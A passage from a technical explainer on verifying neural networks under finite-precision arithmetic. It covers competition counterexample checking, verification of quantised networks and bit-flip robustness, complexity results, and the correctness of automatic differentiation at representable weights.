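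Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter procedure for 2026. The input has to satisfy the stated conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a program called ONNX Runtime and ignore any output that the tool reported. There are three possible results:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed to have proved the property loses points.
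- If the output violates the property only when the organisers allow an error of up to 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample doesn't count against other tools.
- Otherwise, the counterexample is incorrect.

This procedure prevents a tolerance from turning a true property into a false one, but the reference program still rounds, so its results can differ from those of real arithmetic. For N with c = −(1 − 2⁻²⁴), it should output −1 at x = −(1 + 2⁻²³), which would count as a correct counterexample to "N(x) is below −1" even though the exact value is below −1. A tool with a valid proof about real numbers could therefore lose points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the limit can change with the details of execution. Fixing the choice of software makes the verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on that choice.

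### Networks that run on whole numbers

Engineers often save memory and computing time by quantising a network, which means storing its numbers in only a few bits. If the network also calculates with whole numbers, it is clearer which computation to verify, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as every sum fits in the available bits.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe a network of this kind. Each layer works as follows:

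1. Multiply the inputs by the weights and add up the results.
2. Divide by a power of 2 and round down.
3. Replace negative numbers with 0 and numbers above a fixed maximum with that maximum.

These rules determine every bit of the output, so a verifier can prove properties of exactly the function that runs. This is useful because a proof about the real-valued network may not hold for that function. Henzinger and colleagues cite a small network that satisfies or violates a property depending on how many bits it uses, and report that the same happens in networks used in practice.

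Rounding turns each sloping line into a staircase, and the number of steps can double with each additional bit. Methods based on linear inequalities handle so many steps poorly. Henzinger and colleagues instead describe the bits in a logical formula and give it to an SMT solver. They shorten the formula by computing some values in advance, using only as many bits as each value needs, and removing repeated calculations. This made verification up to about a thousand times faster than with earlier tools for quantised networks.

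Other quantised networks store whole-number weights but still calculate in floating point. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set the step size for a layer with Q-bit weights by dividing its largest absolute weight by 2^(Q−1) − 1. They then round each weight to the nearest whole number of steps. The output layer of N has weights 1 and c. With c = −0.99 and 4 bits, the step is 1/7, so c is −6.93 steps. This rounds to −7 steps, or −1, and the kink disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 1/127, so c rounds to −126 steps, or about −0.992, and the kink remains.

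Zhang and colleagues also consider changes to the stored weights while the network is in use. An attacker may be able to flip a bit in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight of 85, for example, changes it to −43. For N with c = −1, flipping any bit of c creates a kink. Zhang and colleagues use linear bounds to check many possible flips together, then use mixed-integer programming where the bounds are too loose. They tested networks with 4 to 8 bits per weight and 30 to 5,120 hidden nodes, and proved for most of them that the flips they considered would not cause a violation. However, these networks convert their weights back to floating-point numbers before calculating, so the order of addition can still affect the output.

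### Is finite precision harder to verify?

Verification is still hard in finite precision, even though there are only finitely many inputs to check. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that reachability remains NP-complete for networks that use a finite-precision format. It is in NP because one run of the network is enough to check a proposed input. It is NP-hard because the networks that encode logical formulas need only simple weights such as 0, ½ and 1, which practically every format can store exactly. If the order of addition can vary, a counterexample can include the order too, so it is still quick to check.

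Henzinger and colleagues had proved a seemingly worse result, that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include all of NP and probably many harder ones. Henzinger and colleagues took this as evidence that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones.

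Alsmann and colleagues argue that this result is widely misunderstood. The result allows properties in bit-vector logic, which can state conditions on individual bits, and it treats the number of bits as a separate part of the problem, written as an ordinary number. Writing 1,000,000 takes only seven digits, so a single input can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, and just writing down a proposed counterexample could take too long. This can't happen if the weights are already in the chosen format, because each weight is then as long as an input number.

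| Format | Linear conditions | Conditions on bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights are already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Number of bits given separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits given separately, floating-point with a fixed exponent size | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits given separately, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact difficulty unknown |

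A fixed-point format always has the same number of digits after the point. Floating-point numbers are harder to handle because the computer has to line up their digits before adding them, and the shift can be very long if the exponents can be large.

Networks with 8-bit or 32-bit weights belong in the first row of the table, so finite precision doesn't put them in a harder class than real-valued networks. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible. But problems in the same class can differ greatly in practical difficulty. Henzinger and colleagues found that tools for quantised networks could handle only much smaller networks than tools for real-valued ones could.

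### Slopes at stored weights

The usual guarantee for the derivatives used in training is also about real numbers. Automatic differentiation gives the true derivative almost everywhere for programs made of PAP (piecewise analytic under analytic partition) functions. But the numbers a computer can store form a finite set, which has measure zero, so the guarantee would still hold if the result were wrong for every one of them.

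Suppose a computer could store only 0, 1 and 2. With c = −1, the average of N(x), N(x − 1) and N(x − 2) is x − 1, which has slope 1. At each of the three numbers, one of the terms is at its apparent kink, where the software takes that term's slope to be 0. So the software computes an average slope of ⅔ at every number the computer can store.

Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) show in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* that if every node in a network has its own bias, a weight added to its input, automatic differentiation gives the true derivative with respect to the weights wherever one exists. Such biases are common, and training uses derivatives with respect to the weights.

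To see why biases matter, take ReLU(w) − ReLU(−w), for which the software wrongly returns a slope of 0 at w = 0. With biases, the function is

ReLU(w + b₁) − ReLU(−w + b₂).

This function has a real kink when w, b₁ and b₂ are all 0, because it equals ReLU(b₁) if only b₁ changes. It has no true derivative there, so the software's result isn't an error. Lee and colleagues also prove that at such kinks the result is always a limit of true derivatives at nearby weights, provided the software chooses its slopes for each activation function in the same way. Without biases, the result may not be such a limit. For ReLU(w) − ½·ReLU(−w), the software returns 0 at w = 0, but the slopes on either side are ½ and 1.

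Kinks are also rare among the possible weights if the format has enough bits. If the network's input and all the weights except one node's bias are fixed, at most one value of that bias puts the node exactly at its kink. In a format with K numbers, each ReLU is therefore at its kink for at most 1/K of all possible settings of the weights. With a million ReLUs and 32-bit weights, at most about 0.02% of settings put any ReLU at its kink. With 16-bit weights, K is at most 65,536, so the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

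This counts all possible settings equally, but training doesn't choose weights at random. Many networks start training with every bias at exactly 0, which makes a node's input more likely to be at a kink of its activation function. For a network with biases, software can quickly check whether there is a kink at the current weights, so we don't have to rely on the average. There is one exactly when some node's input is at a kink of its activation function and the computed slope of the output with respect to that node isn't zero. The same question is NP-hard for networks in general.

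Some common layers don't meet the condition, because many of their nodes share a bias. Lee and colleagues prove similar limits on how often automatic differentiation can fail for many networks with such layers. All these results assume that the weights are numbers the computer can store but that the calculations are exact, so they don't cover the underflow in OpenAI's linear network.
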